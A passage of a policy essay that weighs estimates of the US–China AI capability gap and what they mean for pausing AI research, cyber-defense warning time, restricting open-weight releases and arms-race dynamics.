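It may be too pessimistic to assume that Chinese developers would keep their pace during a US pause. scaling01 notes that catching up is easier than leading because developers behind the frontier can see which direction to take. If Chinese developers rely on American models for ideas or training data, a US pause would slow them down too, especially as they got close to the frontier.

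Parrack also disputes that the lead in months is the right thing to protect. Pacing here means running AI research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. The US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese competitor, which Parrack estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. At that speed, a US company that had fallen behind by 1.5 months of Chinese progress could catch up in about 1.7 months. This weakens the objection to the plan in the table's first row, but the calculation relies on a rough estimate and assumes that China would not use its brief lead to accelerate its own research.

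Others who think the US has room for safety measures also point to advantages beyond model scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would cost perhaps 1 to 2%, compared with a tenfold US advantage in compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "self-sabotage" and argues that the US is already behind in open-weight models, so it has no lead to give up there.

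### Released and unreleased models

The relevant gap for a slowdown is between each side's best models, public or not. scaling01 suspects that in July OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because it was unclear whether they could legally release them. If so, Kimi K3 appeared to catch up partly because of caution in the US. A government that loosened its safety rules because the public gap was small would then be responding to a gap that those rules had helped to shrink.

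Developers know about their own unreleased models but not their rivals'. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and that DeepSeek's rapid progress then cast doubt on this. But R1's measured lag behind o1-preview was at least 4.3 months, so the estimate may have been about right, and officials may simply have expected four to six months to feel longer.

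The US government could do more to find out for itself. In testimony to Congress in April 2025, Fist recommended a dedicated team to predict what unreleased models can do from research papers, code, intelligence and information from US developers. The government has also been slow to share what it knows. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department's leadership left the results unpublished for months. Results delayed that long are of little use for managing a lead of several months. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took only days.

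### Warning time for defenders

AISI treats the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for cyber defenders. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, block them or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have limited time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use similar models without safeguards.

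Part of the lag has usually passed by the time an evaluator publishes it. AISI's estimate of four to seven months came out in the second half of July 2026, more than three months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. If the lag is counted from that launch, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November, which left defenders about three weeks to three and a half months after publication. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and it nearly equaled Mythos Preview at building complete exploits.

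The estimate worked well in this case, although AISI had warned that this was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the recent jump in capability. A lag measured from earlier models can be very wrong for a new ability that is unusually hard to copy or depends on a training method that soon becomes public.

Different kinds of attack also become possible at different times. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with limited skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with vague instructions. By June 2026, Uren writes, the hacker could have automated the work just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. By then, defenders had no time left to prepare for attacks of this kind, even though open models still trailed the frontier by months.

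Defenders differ in how much time they need. Four months is plenty for installing a software update but may be too little for a hospital to replace old equipment. A lag is useful as a warning only if someone compares it with the time a particular defense takes.

### Whether to restrict open release

People also disagree about what a small gap means for open-weight models. Uren thinks governments should improve cybersecurity instead of imposing strong guardrails or export bans on frontier models, because attackers will get capable models anyway. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) cites Chinese progress to argue against limits on open-weight models in the US. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the same AISI estimate as a sign that powerful capabilities are becoming easier for bad actors to get. It also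 quotes Amodei saying that open models "potentially present a higher risk", although he wants safety tests for all powerful models.

The risk from releasing a new open-weight model depends on what it adds to the models people can already download, so the gap between open and closed models isn't enough on its own to settle the question of open release. Amazon's Ergo, for instance, came out when the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available, so it probably gave attackers little new. Releasing a model well ahead of K3.1 Pro would make a larger difference. An American ban on open releases would stop a US company from releasing such a model, but people could still download Chinese models.

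### Claims about national advantage

Bauschard points out that "Who leads in AI?" can refer to hacking, robotics, scientific discovery, manufacturing or consumer use, and that different countries may lead in each. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. For example, if China could attack American infrastructure in ways US systems could not detect, its position on a general leaderboard would hardly matter.

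A comparison of models can leave out how much AI each country is able to run. Parrack's compute figures imply that the US could run about nine times as much AI as China, for military as well as economic work, even if the gap between their best models were zero. Better American models would add to that advantage.

Adoption may favor China in some areas. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese models trail by "several months or more", but China's national programs focus on bringing AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and government. Leavy reports that people downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models three billion times in six months. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer can download a model many times, but benchmarks don't measure use at all. In 2025, NIST listed adoption separately from performance and found DeepSeek behind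 in both. It also noted that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models.

### Do gap figures make the race faster?

Either a small gap or a large one can become a reason to speed up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Sacks used the same news to argue against regulation. A large or growing American lead could have a similar effect in China, because leaders there might think they were running out of time to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might attack American interests or move against Taiwan if they believed US companies were close to human-level AI.

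There is very little evidence about whether published gap figures have such effects. In September 2026 the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote of having "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu's reason was that other companies would build the technology anyway, not the size of a measured gap. China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as a Cold War script, but the essay had also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). OpenAI cited safety when it postponed an open-weight model in 2025. Some observers suspected that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K2 had influenced the decision, but they were speculating about a competing product, not a gap figure.

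Anthropic's six-week delay is an example of the opposite, since Amodei described the US lead as short and the company slowed down anyway. No study seems to have compared developers' spending or release dates before and after a surprising gap figure. Such a comparison would be difficult because the new model that changes the figure also gives competitors a direct reason to react.

### Acting on a rough estimate

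The best defense of using these figures is that governments have to decide about chips, testing and cyber defense now. If they ignore every estimate because none is exact, they will still have to guess the size of the gap, and their guess will probably be worse.

Rough agreement between the estimates is enough for some of these decisions. The four lags in the three-month example range from 1.5 to 11 months, so they all put the US ahead by less than a year. The US therefore can't pause alone for several years and expect to stay in front. A six-week delay fits within all four lags, though only barely within the shortest, and by the AI Futures Project's estimate it uses up only a few days of the lead. The choice of figure matters most for plans in between, such as a three-month pause. The estimates also conflict on whether the gap is growing.

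Other measures make sense at any of these lags. AISI's advice to invest in basic cybersecurity is sound whether open models are four months behind or seven. So is protecting model weights, since a successful theft could wipe out a lead of 11 months as easily as one of six weeks.
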